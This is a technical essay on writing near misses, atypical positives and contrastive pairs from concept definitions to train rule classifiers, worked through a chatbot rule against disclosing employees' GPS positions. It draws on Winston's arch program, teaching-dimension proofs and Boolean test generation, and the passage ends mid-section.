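# Generating near-miss and boundary examples from concept definitions

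## Definitions, boundaries and the kinds of training example

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or chatbot replies that break a company's rules and replies that follow them. The usual way to build one is to collect real cases, pay people to label them, and train a model on the labels. Nobody has to state exactly what the category is, because the annotators' labels define it.

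Language models have made another route practical. Someone writes a *concept definition*, which states what falls under the category, usually as conditions with thresholds and exceptions. A language model then writes examples that fall inside and outside the definition, and the classifier trains on them. The same examples can train the chatbot itself, if the training rewards replies on the permitted side. Clear cases are easy to produce this way. Cases near the edge of the definition are harder to write and much harder to label, and the evidence that they are worth the effort is mixed.

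Anthropic used this approach to guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of plain-English rules that names both restricted content, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model that had not been trained to refuse wrote queries across all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to each query. A second step translated and paraphrased the results for variety. A classifier trained without examples of harmless chemistry may not learn to allow it, and Sharma and colleagues call the permitted half of the list essential for limiting needless refusals.

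### One rule and its four conditions

Businesses want narrower rules than "no chemical weapons". *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) presents guardrail models, which are classifiers that flag breaches in a chatbot's conversations, for rules that each business writes for itself. Their dataset, DynaBench, began with about 500 handwritten rules. Language models expanded these to 5,000, and the researchers combined them into 40,000 policies. For each policy, a language model wrote a dialogue between an invented customer and agent, following instructions on whether the agent should comply. A stronger model then labelled the dialogue one rule at a time. Human annotators checked 743 of the training dialogues and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

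One rule in the DynaBench test set reads: "Never disclose the GPS coordinate locations of individual employees." Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, later trained a classifier for this rule on generated data alone. Treat the breach of the rule as the concept, so that a positive is a conversation in which the assistant breaks it. Four conditions then have to hold together:

1. The assistant discloses something.
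2. What it discloses is a GPS position.
3. The position is that of one individual.
4. That individual is an employee.

Let *c*ᵢ(*x*) be 1 if conversation *x* meets condition *i* and 0 if it does not. The concept is the product *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃*c*₄, which equals 1 only when every condition holds, and the number of broken conditions is *d*(*x*) = 4 − (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄). This count depends on how one splits the sentence into conditions, and the conditions are not fully independent (a conversation that contains no position also fails the condition on whose position it is). The count is still a usable measure of how far outside the rule a conversation lies.

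Suppose a parcel company's chatbot has to obey the rule. A customer asks where her driver is, and the chatbot replies that Marta Ruiz is at 51.5072, −0.1276. This reply is a *typical positive*, an example that plainly meets every condition. Another customer asks how to claim for a broken vase, and the chatbot explains the claims form. This reply is a *typical negative*, an example that plainly fails several conditions. It mentions no position, individual or employee.

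A *near miss* is a negative that resembles a positive and fails the definition in very few respects, ideally one. The term goes back to Patrick Winston's program of about 1970, which learned to recognise arches made of toy blocks. Suppose the customer's father is collecting the parcel and has shared his phone's position through the company's app. She asks where he is, and the assistant reads out his coordinates. The case meets every condition of the rule except one, because the father is not an employee, so *d* = 1. DynaBench contains a near miss for a different rule, which bars the agent from bringing up tax-haven topics such as shell companies. A user wants seashells for a niece's birthday, and the agent recommends a firm called Cayman Shells Ltd., which ships actual shells, so the correct label is a pass.

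An *atypical positive* meets the definition but looks unlike the usual cases. For example, the assistant says that it cannot share a driver's position, then pastes a map link whose address contains the driver's latitude and longitude. The reply reads like a refusal but is a breach. DynaBench includes another example, in which a gym must not reveal its members' appointment times. A user asks for slots before noon if a certain member trains on 15 August, and after noon otherwise. The agent offers 9am and 10am, which reveals that the member trains that day without mentioning her. Near misses and atypical positives together make up the *boundary examples*. The count *d* identifies near misses but cannot identify atypical positives, since every positive has *d* = 0. A positive is atypical if it bears little resemblance to the other positives.

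In an *undecided case*, the definition as written does not settle the label. Suppose the driver is a self-employed courier who invoices by the parcel. He may not be an employee under employment law, but whoever wrote the rule may well have meant anyone who delivers for the company. Reading the rule more carefully will not settle this, so somebody has to amend it or drop the example. Hoover and colleagues had their labelling model attach an ambiguity score to every label, with 10 for cases where people would be guessing. Their instructions to the model include a dialogue that scores 10 but is still labelled "not violated". The rule there applies only to enterprise customers, and the user has said only that he has a question. Defaulting to "not violated" is convenient, but it gives a definite label to a case that the rule leaves undecided.

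The kinds so far depend on the definition and on what the usual cases look like. A *hard negative* depends on a particular model, because it is a negative that the model tends to mistake for a positive. Suppose the assistant tells a customer, "We never give out the GPS locations of individual employees." The sentence gives nobody's location and fails three of the four conditions. A crude classifier that relies on vocabulary will still flag it, because it contains nearly every word of the rule. A better classifier passes it, so it is not a hard negative for that classifier. Near misses are often hard negatives, but one has to run a model to find out.

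A *counterfactual edit* is a small change to an existing example that reverses its correct label. Replacing the two numbers in the reply about Marta Ruiz with "four stops away" removes the breach, because a rough distance is not a GPS position. A *contrastive pair* is a positive and a negative that differ only in what decides the label, such as "Omar from our delivery staff is at 51.5072, −0.1276" and "Omar from your contact list is at 51.5072, −0.1276". A *minimal pair* is a contrastive pair with the smallest possible difference. An example and its edited version always form a contrastive pair, but a writer can also create both examples from scratch.

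Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, generated pairs from scratch for concepts such as ambition and envy. They took sentences from old novels as templates and gave the concept's definition to two copies of the same language model. Following the template's structure, one copy wrote a sentence with the concept present and the other wrote one with it absent. A separate prompted classifier relabelled every sentence against the definition, and they kept only pairs with opposite labels. In one pair for ambition, Jake aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah needs the followers to see something. The sentences share a structure but also differ in the name, the verb and the presence of a number, so the pair is contrastive but not minimal. If numbers appeared mainly in the ambitious sentences, a classifier could learn to use them as a *shortcut*,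 a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

### The concept's boundary and the classifier's boundary

The word "boundary" has two meanings in this literature, and papers do not always distinguish them. The definition sets the *concept boundary*, which separates conversations that meet all the conditions from those that fail at least one. A trained classifier computes a probability *p*(*x*) that conversation *x* is a positive and answers yes above some threshold, commonly 0.5. Its *decision boundary* is the surface where *p*(*x*) equals the threshold. Retraining the classifier on different data shifts the decision boundary but not the concept boundary.

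An example can be close to the concept's boundary but far from the classifier's decision boundary, or the reverse. The father's coordinates are one condition away from a breach, so they lie at the edge of the concept. But if a classifier's training set held only typical examples, in which every conversation with coordinates was a breach and no other conversation was, the classifier could rely on coordinates alone. It might then give the father's case a probability of 0.98, which is far from the decision boundary and on the wrong side of it. The sentence about never giving out GPS locations fails three conditions, so it is nowhere near a breach. However, its vocabulary raises the classifier's probability while its lack of numbers lowers it, so the result could be 0.51, close to the decision boundary.

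An instruction to "generate examples near the boundary" is therefore incomplete. The wording of the definition is enough to derive examples near the concept's boundary. Finding examples near the decision boundary takes a model and some measurements. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, use one such measurement, which comes from earlier work on human-written data. Train a classifier for *T* steps, and at each step *t* record the probability *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*) that it gives to the example's own label *y*. The mean over all steps is the example's confidence, and the standard deviation is its variability:

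γ(*x*, *y*) = (1/*T*) Σₜ *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*)

σ(*x*, *y*) = √[(1/*T*) Σₜ (*p*ₜ(*y*|*x*) − γ(*x*, *y*))²]

Examples with high confidence and low variability count as easy, those with low confidence and low variability as hard, and those with high variability as ambiguous. The ambiguous ones tend to lie closer to the decision boundary. Neither measure uses the definition of the concept, so a plain breach with the wrong label can count as hard, and an example can count as ambiguous even when the rule completely settles the case.

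### Why generated examples tend to be typical

A language model asked for examples and non-examples of the GPS rule, with no further guidance, will probably produce examples about drivers with coordinates and non-examples about refunds. Part of the reason is that almost every possible conversation is a non-example, so a question about a broken vase is as correct an answer as the father's coordinates. The request doesn't determine which correct answer the model gives, and there is decent evidence that language models favour familiar ones.

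People also favour typical members of a category. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), a comparison of human and machine categories, draws on psychology experiments from the 1970s in which people rated an orange as a more typical fruit than a squash, and a dress as more typical clothing than a band-aid. Models appear to lean further the same way. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models to name one member of each category and compared their answers with the first answers American undergraduates had given around 2004. In 18 of 20 categories, the most common answer took a larger share among the models than among the students. The paper warns that this is not a matched experiment, because the students were listing as many members as they could, and that the 20 categories lean towards those with an obvious best example. It also measures agreement between models, which is different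 from one model repeating itself, and naming a fruit is a very different task from writing a non-example of a privacy breach.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes mode collapse, in which a language model's outputs become too similar, to annotators' preference for familiar text. After its initial training, a model usually goes through a further stage in which annotators choose between outputs and the model learns to produce what they prefer. Because annotators systematically favour familiar text, the model learns to write it, and its outputs become less varied. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, produce outputs more varied than the data they should match. Showing the generator a few human examples does not reliably prevent low diversity. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*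 (2026), a study of classification in 11 languages, observed lower diversity in its samples and lists the human examples in the prompt as a possible cause.

Lago and colleagues tested whether open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters write harder examples when simply asked to. They compared four prompts. The first only described the task, the second added two human examples, the third supplied examples from the easy, hard and ambiguous regions, and the fourth also explicitly told the model to write ambiguous samples. None of these changes had a consistent effect on the confidence or variability of the results. For sentiment and emotion classification, most of the generated sets were easier to learn than the human-written ones. For parsing sentences into grammatical trees, they were harder, but the models often produced malformed trees. These models are small by the standards of 2026, and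 a stronger one might do better. The prompts also asked for difficulty in general, without naming a condition for the generator to break.

Typical data can still be useful. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), which also starts from the problem of stereotyped outputs, found that generated data could match human-written data on particular classification tasks or beat it by as much as 15.4 points of F1. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. An argument for boundary examples needs evidence that they improve on the results from typical data.

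### Test data like and unlike the training data

A classifier *generalises* if it gives correct answers on examples that it did not train on. How hard this is depends on where the new examples come from. *In-distribution* test data comes from the same source as the training data, with the same generator, prompts and style. *Out-of-distribution* data comes from somewhere else, such as real customers or another company. A shortcut works as well in an in-distribution test as it did in training. For example, if neither the training set nor the test set contains a negative with coordinates in it, a classifier that flags every pair of coordinates can get a perfect score. It will then wrongly flag real customers' messages that contain coordinates but don't fit the concept.

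One of Mazza and Levi's GPS classifiers, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on their generated data, scored 97% on 117 test conversations generated by a similar procedure and 85% on 112 human-annotated ones. GPT-4.1, which had no training on the generated data, fell from 97% to 82% on the same two tests. Much of the trained model's 12-point drop is therefore probably due to the human-annotated test being harder. Without GPT-4.1's scores, there would be no way to distinguish this from a drop caused by unfamiliar data.

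Test data can also differ from training data to varying degrees. Hoover and colleagues kept their test rules entirely separate from their training rules, which is stricter than testing old rules on new conversations. After training on DynaBench data, a model with 4 billion parameters rose from an F1 of 26.7 to 75.4 on the DynaBench test. It also rose from 41.0 to 68.0 on WildGuard, a benchmark of conventional harms that the DynaBench training data leaves out. Training on conventional safety data instead gave 79.6 on WildGuard and only 33.3 on DynaBench. Training on the generated rules therefore also helped with conventional harms, though each dataset helped most on its own kind of test. *LPG* (2026), a paper on a rival guardrail, objects that even new rules can share the phrasing and ordering of the old ones. It argues that DynaGuard has probably overfitted to these patterns, and adds a version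 of the benchmark with altered policies to measure how much of the accuracy depends on them.

The usual terms for test sets, such as "in-distribution", can mislead when the training data is generated. In the sentiment task of Lago and colleagues, a classifier trained on human-written film reviews scored 58.1% on held-out film reviews and 57.1% on Yelp reviews of businesses. Classifiers trained on data from four language models scored between 38.3% and 43.0% on the film reviews and between 37.6% and 44.1% on Yelp. The paper calls the film reviews in-distribution, which is accurate only for the classifier trained on human reviews. The other four had never trained on text from either test's source, and poor labels in the generated data may also have lowered their scores.

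## Why changing one condition can teach more than many typical examples

Adding typical conversations will not correct a classifier that relies on coordinates alone, because they fit that shortcut as well as they fit the GPS rule. A single conversation like the one about the customer's father contradicts the shortcut. Winston's arch program showed more than fifty years ago that a program can learn a lot from one well-chosen negative example.

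### Winston's arches

Winston described the program in a 1970 doctoral thesis at MIT, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, and published a version as a book chapter in 1975. The program worked on symbolic descriptions of scenes, which listed the blocks, their shapes and colours, and relations such as "supports" and "touches". Winston, in *Lecture 15*, a recorded MIT class, later took students through the way it learns what an arch is:

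1. The teacher shows an arch, with two upright blocks carrying a third. The program stores the description as its first model, with no information about which parts matter.
2. The teacher shows a near miss in which the top block no longer rests on the uprights. The two "supports" links have gone and nothing else has changed, so the program marks them "must support".
3. The teacher pushes the uprights together and says that this isn't an arch either. The only new links are "touches" links between the uprights, and the program marks them "must not touch".
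4. The teacher shows an arch with a red top. The model's top was white, so the program now allows red or white.
5. The teacher shows an arch with a blue top. If red, white and blue are the only colours in this world, the program now accepts any colour.
6. The teacher shows an arch with a wedge on top. The program has a hierarchy in which bricks and wedges are both blocks, and blocks are toys. It generalises only as far as "block".

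In this procedure, positive examples always loosen the model and near misses always tighten it. The tightening works because the near miss differs from the model in only one kind of relation. If the teacher had shown a heap of red wedges and called it a non-arch, the program could not have determined whether the colour, the shapes or the missing support disqualified it.

McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015), in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*, list limits of Winston's program. Its method for matching two scenes was domain-specific. The teacher had to know how the program represented the concept internally and say which negative examples were near misses. The program kept one description per concept, so it could not learn a concept with alternative forms. Winston tested it only on scenes made of blocks.

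Their own program, ALIGN, finds near misses itself. It compares each new training example with similar ones in memory. If two examples have different labels and their similarity is above a set threshold, ALIGN treats the pair as a near miss. A relation found only in the positive example becomes a provisional requirement, and one found only in the negative becomes a provisional prohibition. Many of these relations are incidental to the pair, so ALIGN uses further positives to prune them, dropping a requirement as soon as a similar positive lacks the relation. It also sorts a category's positives into clusters with separate hypotheses, so that a category can have alternative forms.

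McLure and colleagues tested ALIGN on 44 sketches of things such as arches, bridges and triangles, 16 of which were impostors that belonged to no category. Accuracy was 55% without near misses, and they reported a 7% improvement with them, which is about three more correct answers at most. A second, more convincing test used 60 places circled on a strategy-game map, spread evenly over six categories such as bay, strait and peninsula. ALIGN reached 77%, against 62% for the same program without near misses and 53% for a version that copied the label of a similar stored example. The 77% and 62% are each system's best score over a range of similarity thresholds, so both are somewhat optimistic. When the threshold was low, ALIGN compared pairs that were not very alike and produced many hypotheses about incidental differences.

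### Six examples for four conditions

The advantage of changing one thing at a time can be made exact for definitions that are conjunctions, meaning that every condition has to hold. Describe each conversation by *n* yes/no features. A rule with *k* conditions fixes the values of *k* features and ignores the rest. For the GPS rule *k* is 4, and the ignored features might include whether the customer is angry and whether the reply opens with an apology. Now give a learner these *k* + 2 labelled examples:

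- a positive *a*;
- a second positive *b*, which has the opposite value from *a* on every ignored feature;
- *k* near misses, each a copy of *a* with one condition broken.

Only one conjunction fits all the labels. To see why, let *h* be any conjunction that fits them.

1. *h* cannot test an ignored feature. Since *a* and *b* have opposite values on it, a test of that feature would reject one of them, and both are positives.
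2. Whatever *h* does test must therefore be among the *k* relevant features, and it must require the values that *a* has, because it accepts *a*.
3. Suppose *h* leaves out condition *i*. The near miss that breaks condition *i* agrees with *a* on everything else, so *h* accepts it. But its label is negative, which is a contradiction.

So *h* contains all *k* conditions and nothing more, which makes it the definition itself. For the GPS rule, the six conversations could look like this:

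| What the assistant does | Condition broken | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that Marta Ruiz, a driver, is at 51.5072, −0.1276 | none | breach |
| Declines to help, then pastes a map link containing a driver's coordinates | none | breach |
| Thanks a customer who has typed in Marta's coordinates herself | it discloses something | no breach |
| Replies that Marta Ruiz is four stops away | it is a GPS position | no breach |
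| Gives the coordinates of the midpoint between all the drivers on shift | it is one individual's | no breach |
| Replies that the customer's father is at 51.5072, −0.1276 | the individual is an employee | no breach |

Real conversations only approximate the construction. The two breaches differ in tone and format, but they surely share some features that the rule ignores, such as being in English.

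Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, prove that no smaller set is enough. They define a teaching sequence as a list of labelled examples that only one concept in a given class fits. Each concept has a shortest teaching sequence, and the class's *teaching dimension* is the length of the longest of these. For a conjunction with *r* relevant features out of *n*, they find that the shortest sequence has min(*r* + 2, *n* + 1) examples, which is six for four conditions and at least one irrelevant feature. When every feature is relevant, the minimum is *n* + 1 because a second positive example is unnecessary.

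The lower bound also has a short proof. The teacher needs at least two positives, because with only one, a rule that requires every feature of that positive still fits. The teacher also needs at least *k* negatives. If there are only *k* − 1, we can choose, for each negative, one condition that it breaks. The conjunction of those conditions rejects all the negatives and accepts every positive, but it is the wrong rule because it has at most *k* − 1 conditions.

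The number of examples needed does not depend on the total number of features, as long as some are irrelevant. With 20 features there are 3²⁰ possible conjunctions, about 3.5 billion, because a rule can require each feature to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it. Six examples eliminate all but one, so any learner that chooses a conjunction consistent with those examples must choose the right one.

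No number of typical examples can do this. Suppose the positives are varied enough to rule out every ignored feature, and each negative breaks all four conditions, like the conversation about the broken vase. Any rule that tests at least one of the four conditions then fits the data, and there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 such rules. Adding more conversations like the one about the vase eliminates none of them. The father's conversation eliminates every rule that omits the employee condition, which leaves 8, and the other three near misses reduce that to 4, then 2, then 1.

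A negative example that breaks two conditions is less informative. If the assistant gives the coordinates of a parked fleet of rental vans, the position belongs neither to one individual nor to an employee. This example eliminates only the 3 rules that test neither condition, leaving 12. The learner knows that at least one of the two conditions matters but cannot tell which.

Computer scientists call the set of rules that still fit the examples a *version space*. *Efficient Specialization of Relational Concepts* (VanLehn, 1989) explains how a program can store a version space by keeping only its most specific and most general rules. Before any near miss, the most specific rule in the GPS case has all four conditions, and the most general rules are the four that test a single condition each. After the father's conversation, the only one of those four that still fits the examples is the rule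 that flags anything involving an individual employee.

Young, Plotkin and Linz, in *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task*, read Winston's program as an early attempt at the same method. In their version, a hypothesis is a pair of bounds. Positive examples move only the lower bound, and negative examples move only the upper bound. The order of the examples does not affect the final result. If all the positive examples come first, the learner never has to retract anything.

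VanLehn's program, which learned procedures from examples, shows how much computation it can take to work out what a negative implies. When one of its general rules wrongly accepted a negative, the program had to find every minimal way to tighten that rule, using 30 to 150 candidate conditions. The original algorithm often took 30 hours or more to process a few negatives. VanLehn's faster algorithm cut this to a minute or two, but the underlying problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm is efficient in every case. A negative that lacks a single condition avoids most of the search, because there is only one condition to add.

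Definitions with thresholds work similarly. Goldman and Kearns show that 2 + 2*d* examples are enough to teach a concept that consists of a range on each of *d* numerical scales. For a rule that covers refunds of £20 to £200 requested 7 to 30 days after delivery, the two positives are £20 on day 7 and £200 on day 30. The four negatives are £19 on day 7, £20 on day 6, £201 on day 30 and £200 on day 31.

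Rules with alternatives are harder to teach. A rule might forbid employees' coordinates or customers' home addresses, and a teacher can treat each alternative as a separate conjunction, provided the examples for one do not satisfy the other. When no condition requires a feature to be absent, this takes at most one example per condition plus one per alternative. However, the learner has to know in advance how many alternatives there are, because the teacher can force it to add one but cannot stop it from adding more. Lee, Servedio and Wan note in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case* that many richer classes of concept need exponentially many examples in the worst case, but they find that rules made of alternatives are much easier to teach on average.

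### How long random sampling would take

One could wait for near misses to occur instead of constructing them. Teaching the GPS rule requires all four kinds, because a rule that drops condition *i* gives a different answer from the full rule only on conversations that break condition *i* alone.

Assume that the conditions are independent and that each holds in half of all conversations. A conversation that breaks one particular condition and meets the other three has a probability of

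*q* = (1/2)³ × (1/2) = 1/16.

There are four kinds to collect. At first any of them will do, so the average wait is 1/(4*q*) draws. Once one kind has turned up, the next new kind takes 1/(3*q*) draws on average, then 1/(2*q*), then 1/*q*. The total is

(1/*q*) × (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 25/(12*q*),

which is 16 × 25/12, or about 33 draws.

Assuming even odds understates the number of random draws needed, because very few customer-service conversations contain a GPS position. If each condition holds one time in ten, then *q* = (1/10)³ × (9/10) = 0.0009, and the same formula gives about 2,300 draws, compared with the four examples a teacher needs. Assuming independence also understates the number. When a delivery company's chatbot discloses one person's coordinates, that person will nearly always be a driver, so fathers will be rarer than the formula assumes.

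The calculation leaves out the positives, which are rarer still. If each condition holds one time in ten, only one conversation in 10,000 is a breach, so finding two takes 20,000 draws on average. People who build real datasets therefore search for positives or write them, and use common cases as the negatives. This solves the shortage of positives but leaves near misses as rare as before.

Whether a near miss is worth including depends on whether the user cares about overall accuracy or the share of alarms that are false. Goldman and Kearns require the learner to identify the concept exactly, but they also mention a looser standard under which a teacher only has to eliminate rules that are far from the right one. The missing near miss can look unimportant by that standard, because a classifier that ignores the employee condition errs on only 9 conversations in 10,000, an accuracy of 99.91%.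 But it flags 10 conversations in 10,000 and only one of them is a breach, so nine out of ten alarms are false.

### Why near misses need atypical positives

Near misses show which conditions are necessary, but not which features are irrelevant. Suppose the learner gets the message about Marta Ruiz and the four near misses made from it, but no other positive example. If there are 20 features, 16 are irrelevant. A rule that requires the four real conditions plus any subset of the message's 16 irrelevant features fits every label. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such rules, and the strictest accepts only conversations that match the original on all 20 features.

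If the learner settles on a rule of this kind, the rule will be too strict. It might require a named driver, a polite tone and coordinates written out as digits in the text, and so miss the map link. Adding more near misses around the same message won't help, since they all share its irrelevant features. Another positive example does help, and it helps more when it differs from the first in more of those features. A second message that differs in only two leaves 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules. One that differs in eight leaves 256, and one that differs in all 16 leaves a single rule.

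The second positive in the proof is therefore an extreme atypical positive, sharing nothing with the first except what the definition requires. In practice, one example can rarely do this, so a writer would spread the differences over several. Random sampling doesn't help much. If each feature is equally likely to be present or absent, the 33 draws that complete the set of near misses include about two positives. Two random positives agree on about half of their irrelevant features, so about eight of these would still look like possible requirements.

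Educational psychologists studied the same errors in people. In a 1972 experiment, Tennyson, Woolley and Merrill examined how the choice of examples and non-examples leads to correct classification or to particular kinds of error. Tennyson followed it with *Effects of negative instances in concept acquisition using a verbal learning task*, a study of 260 seventh-graders learning what an adverb is. Across six versions of the lesson, Tennyson varied the difficulty of the sentences and how closely the examples and non-examples resembled each other in irrelevant respects, to produce overgeneralisation, undergeneralisation and misconception.

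Adverbs can illustrate overgeneralisation, undergeneralisation and misconception. A pupil who calls "friendly" an adverb in "a friendly dog" is overgeneralising, and an adjective ending in -ly would help as a near miss. A pupil who doesn't recognise "soon" as an adverb is undergeneralising, and needs examples of adverbs that don't end in -ly. A misconception combines the two errors. If every adverb in the lesson ends in -ly and no other word does, a pupil can conclude that the ending makes a word an adverb, and will then accept "friendly" and reject "soon". In machine learning this would be called a shortcut, and removing it takes both kinds of boundary example, adjectives that end in -ly and adverbs that don't.

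The experiments support the claim that the choice of examples affects which errors people make, but they are weak evidence about how much a classifier would gain. A seventh-grader has spoken English for years and knows that the lesson has a point, so the pupil will look for a sensible kind of rule. The proof also assumes that the learner looks for the right kind of rule, and it makes two other assumptions.

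### What the argument assumes about labels, features and the learner

The proof assumes that every label is correct, which is hardest to ensure for near misses. If someone labels the father's conversation a breach, it becomes a positive example that differs from Marta's in the employee condition, so the learner concludes that employment is irrelevant. The remaining labels all fit the three-condition rule, so nothing reveals the mistake. If someone mislabels the broken-vase conversation instead, no conjunction fits the data, which at least reveals the error.

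The argument also depends on the learner having features that match the conditions. Winston's program had built-in relations for "supports" and "touches", so removing the support from a scene changed little else in the description. If the existing features can't express what matters, somebody has to add new ones. In *Functions and Frames in the Learning of Structures*, Freiling proposed giving the program descriptions of what objects are for, as well as how they are arranged.

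A text classifier has no built-in feature for "employee". Replacing "Marta Ruiz" with "your father" breaks one condition of the definition, but it also removes a proper name, adds a family word and changes who the customer is asking about. For a classifier that works with words, this near miss differs in several ways, so it is closer to Winston's heap of red wedges. The classifier could learn that "father" makes a disclosure acceptable and still flag the coordinates of neighbours and friends. Whether an example counts as a near miss depends partly on the learner's representation, which is what McLure and colleagues meant when they complained that Winston's teacher had to know the program's internals.

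The last assumption is that the learner searches for a conjunction, and a neural network is the clearest example of a learner that doesn't. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors, and the network can represent a vast range of functions, including ones that treat each near miss as an isolated exception. The proof relied mainly on restricting the learner to conjunctions. If any function of the 20 features were allowed, six labelled examples would fix the answer for 6 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations and leave the other 1,048,570 open. Goldman and Kearns construct an extreme case of the same problem, with one concept that accepts every instance and others that each reject a single instance. To teach the first concept, the teacher has to show every instance, because any instance left out could be an exception.

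Winston contrasts his program, which learns something definite from each example, with neural networks, which go through thousands of examples and learn very little from any one. Four near misses among 10,000 typical conversations only slightly affect the average error, and a network can remove that effect by memorising those four examples.

Actual networks, however, do not treat all functions as equally likely. A pretrained language model has probably learned to distinguish staff from relatives before any training on the GPS rule, and it may pick up the feature "employee" more readily than the word "father". In that case, one near miss could change its answers on many conversations. If the classifier also receives the rule's text as input, it may apply the employee condition correctly from the start, and the near miss would add nothing. The counting argument therefore shows that six examples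 can be enough for some learners and that no number of typical examples can be enough. It does not predict a gain for a language model, which may do better or worse than the logic suggests depending on what it already represents and how it fits new data.

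## Near misses made by breaking one condition of the definition

Somebody has to write the six conversations that teach the GPS rule, and the wording of the rule supplies most of the material. Each condition offers one way to turn a breach into a permitted reply, so a person or a language model can work through the conditions in turn:

1. Split the definition into conditions, and treat each threshold or exception as a condition of its own.
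2. Write a positive that meets all of them.
3. Choose one condition and decide what will take the place of the detail that meets it.
4. Rewrite the positive with that replacement, leaving every other condition intact.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each remaining condition.
6. Write another positive with different irrelevant features, such as the tone, the product or the length, and go through the conditions again.
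7. Store with each example the condition it breaks, the replacement and the positive it came from.

The irrelevant features should change between pairs but stay the same within a pair. If an angry customer gets the coordinates and a polite one gets a rough distance, the pair does not show whether the label depends on the precision or the politeness.

Step 3 needs a specific replacement because "not an employee" is too broad. It covers a neighbour, a film star and a lorry, as well as the self-employed courier, whose label the rule does not determine.

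The table shows the procedure applied to the GPS rule, with a new setting for each condition. The last row is an atypical positive, which the writer produces in step 6 by changing the irrelevant features as much as possible.

| Setting | Breach | Near miss | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat about a late parcel | The customer asks where Priya Nair, a driver, is. The assistant replies that she is at 52.4862, −1.8904 | The customer says that Priya Nair, a driver, is at 52.4862, −1.8904 and asks if that is right. The assistant declines to say | The assistant discloses something |
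| Formal email about a boiler | "Your engineer, Tom Reid, is at 53.4808, −2.2426" | "Your engineer, Tom Reid, is on the ring road" | It is a GPS position |
| Angry complaint about a missed visit | "Your fitter, Ana Lopes, is at 51.4545, −2.5879" | "Our eleven fitters are covering an area centred on 51.4545, −2.5879" | It is one individual's |
| Phone call about a spare key | "Ken Obi, our locksmith, is at 55.9533, −3.1883" | "Ken Obi, your neighbour, is at 55.9533, −3.1883" | The individual is an employee |
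| Developer's request for sample data to test a map | The assistant pastes a live record with a driver's staff number, latitude and longitude | | None |

The third near miss is the easiest to get wrong. "All eleven fitters are at 51.4545, −2.5879 for training" also describes a group, but it reveals where each fitter is, so it is probably a breach.

The record in step 7 shows how many examples test each condition and, after training, which condition a classifier has failed to learn. Hoover and colleagues kept a similar record for the DynaBench test set. They combined 12 kinds of business impact with 16 ways a model can fail. For each dialogue, they wrote a short description of how the agent breaks the policy or avoids doing so, then used language models to help turn it into a conversation. The released test data includes these descriptions.

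### Thresholds, exceptions and alternatives

Suppose the parcel company also requires the assistant to pass a customer to a human once the customer has made the same request three times. A conversation in which the customer makes the request three times is a positive, and one in which they make it twice is a near miss. Software testers also test limits with values just on either side, a method they call boundary-value analysis. Together the two conversations rule out every other minimum. A learner that set the minimum at two would wrongly accept the near miss, and one that set it at four would wrongly reject the positive. The pair does not rule out "exactly three", so the training set also needs a conversation in which the customer makes the request four or more times.

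The wording of a threshold can also make some cases ambiguous. If the rule said "repeats a request three times", some readers would require three requests and others four, because the first request isn't a repetition. The company would have to settle this before anyone could label the examples.

When a condition sets a limit on a continuous scale, the writer also has to decide how close to the limit to go. The GPS rule has an unstated limit of this kind, which is how precise a position has to be. One degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so one decimal place narrows the position to a band about 11 kilometres wide, and four decimal places narrow it to about 11 metres. If the company required at least three decimal places, the pair would be 51.507, −0.128, which counts as a GPS position, and 51.51, −0.13, which does not.

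An exception produces boundary examples on both sides of the definition. Suppose the company amends the GPS rule to read "except to a police officer who gives a case number". If an officer gives a case number and receives a driver's coordinates, the conversation is a near miss, because it would be a breach without the exception. Giving the coordinates to an officer without a case number, or to a private detective with one, is a breach that closely resembles the permitted case. If a dataset includes only the first conversation, a classifier trained on it might label disclosure to anyone who mentions the police as permitted, because no example shows where the exception ends.

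When a definition joins conditions with "or", a near miss must break all of them. For example, under the rule "Never disclose an employee's GPS position or home address", a reply that gives both is still a breach if only the coordinates are deleted. The positives should include cases that meet each condition alone. A NASA tutorial on aircraft software (2001) shows why with the expression "A or B". If one test makes both conditions true and another makes both false, the results cannot distinguish "A or B" from "A and B", from A alone or from B alone. Typical data has the same weakness if its breaches leak everything and its permitted replies leak nothing. Three tests avoid the problem: one with only A true, one with only B true and one with neither true.

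Violating a policy with several rules is also an "or" condition, since breaking any one rule is enough. The median policy in the DynaBench test set has ten rules. A near miss for a policy of that size has to obey all ten, and showing that each rule matters takes ten conversations, each of which breaks a different rule and obeys the rest.

### Test inputs derived from Boolean specifications

Software testers have studied this problem in detail. A program makes decisions by combining conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and a programmer can get the combination wrong. To detect the mistake, a tester needs inputs for which the correct and faulty expressions give different answers. Similarly, a teacher needs examples that the correct definition and a learner's wrong rule classify differently.

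Weyuker, Goradia and Singh (1994), in *Automatically generating test data from a Boolean specification*, presented a family of strategies for choosing such inputs. The idea behind them is that, where possible, every occurrence of a condition should demonstrate its effect on the outcome. Kuhn (1998), in *Fault Classes and Error Detection in Specification Based Testing*, expresses this with the Boolean difference. For an expression *P* and a condition *x*,

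d*P*/d*x* = *P* ⊕ *P*[*x* := ¬*x*]

where ⊕ equals 1 when its two sides differ. The difference is 1 in exactly those situations where changing *x* alone changes the answer.

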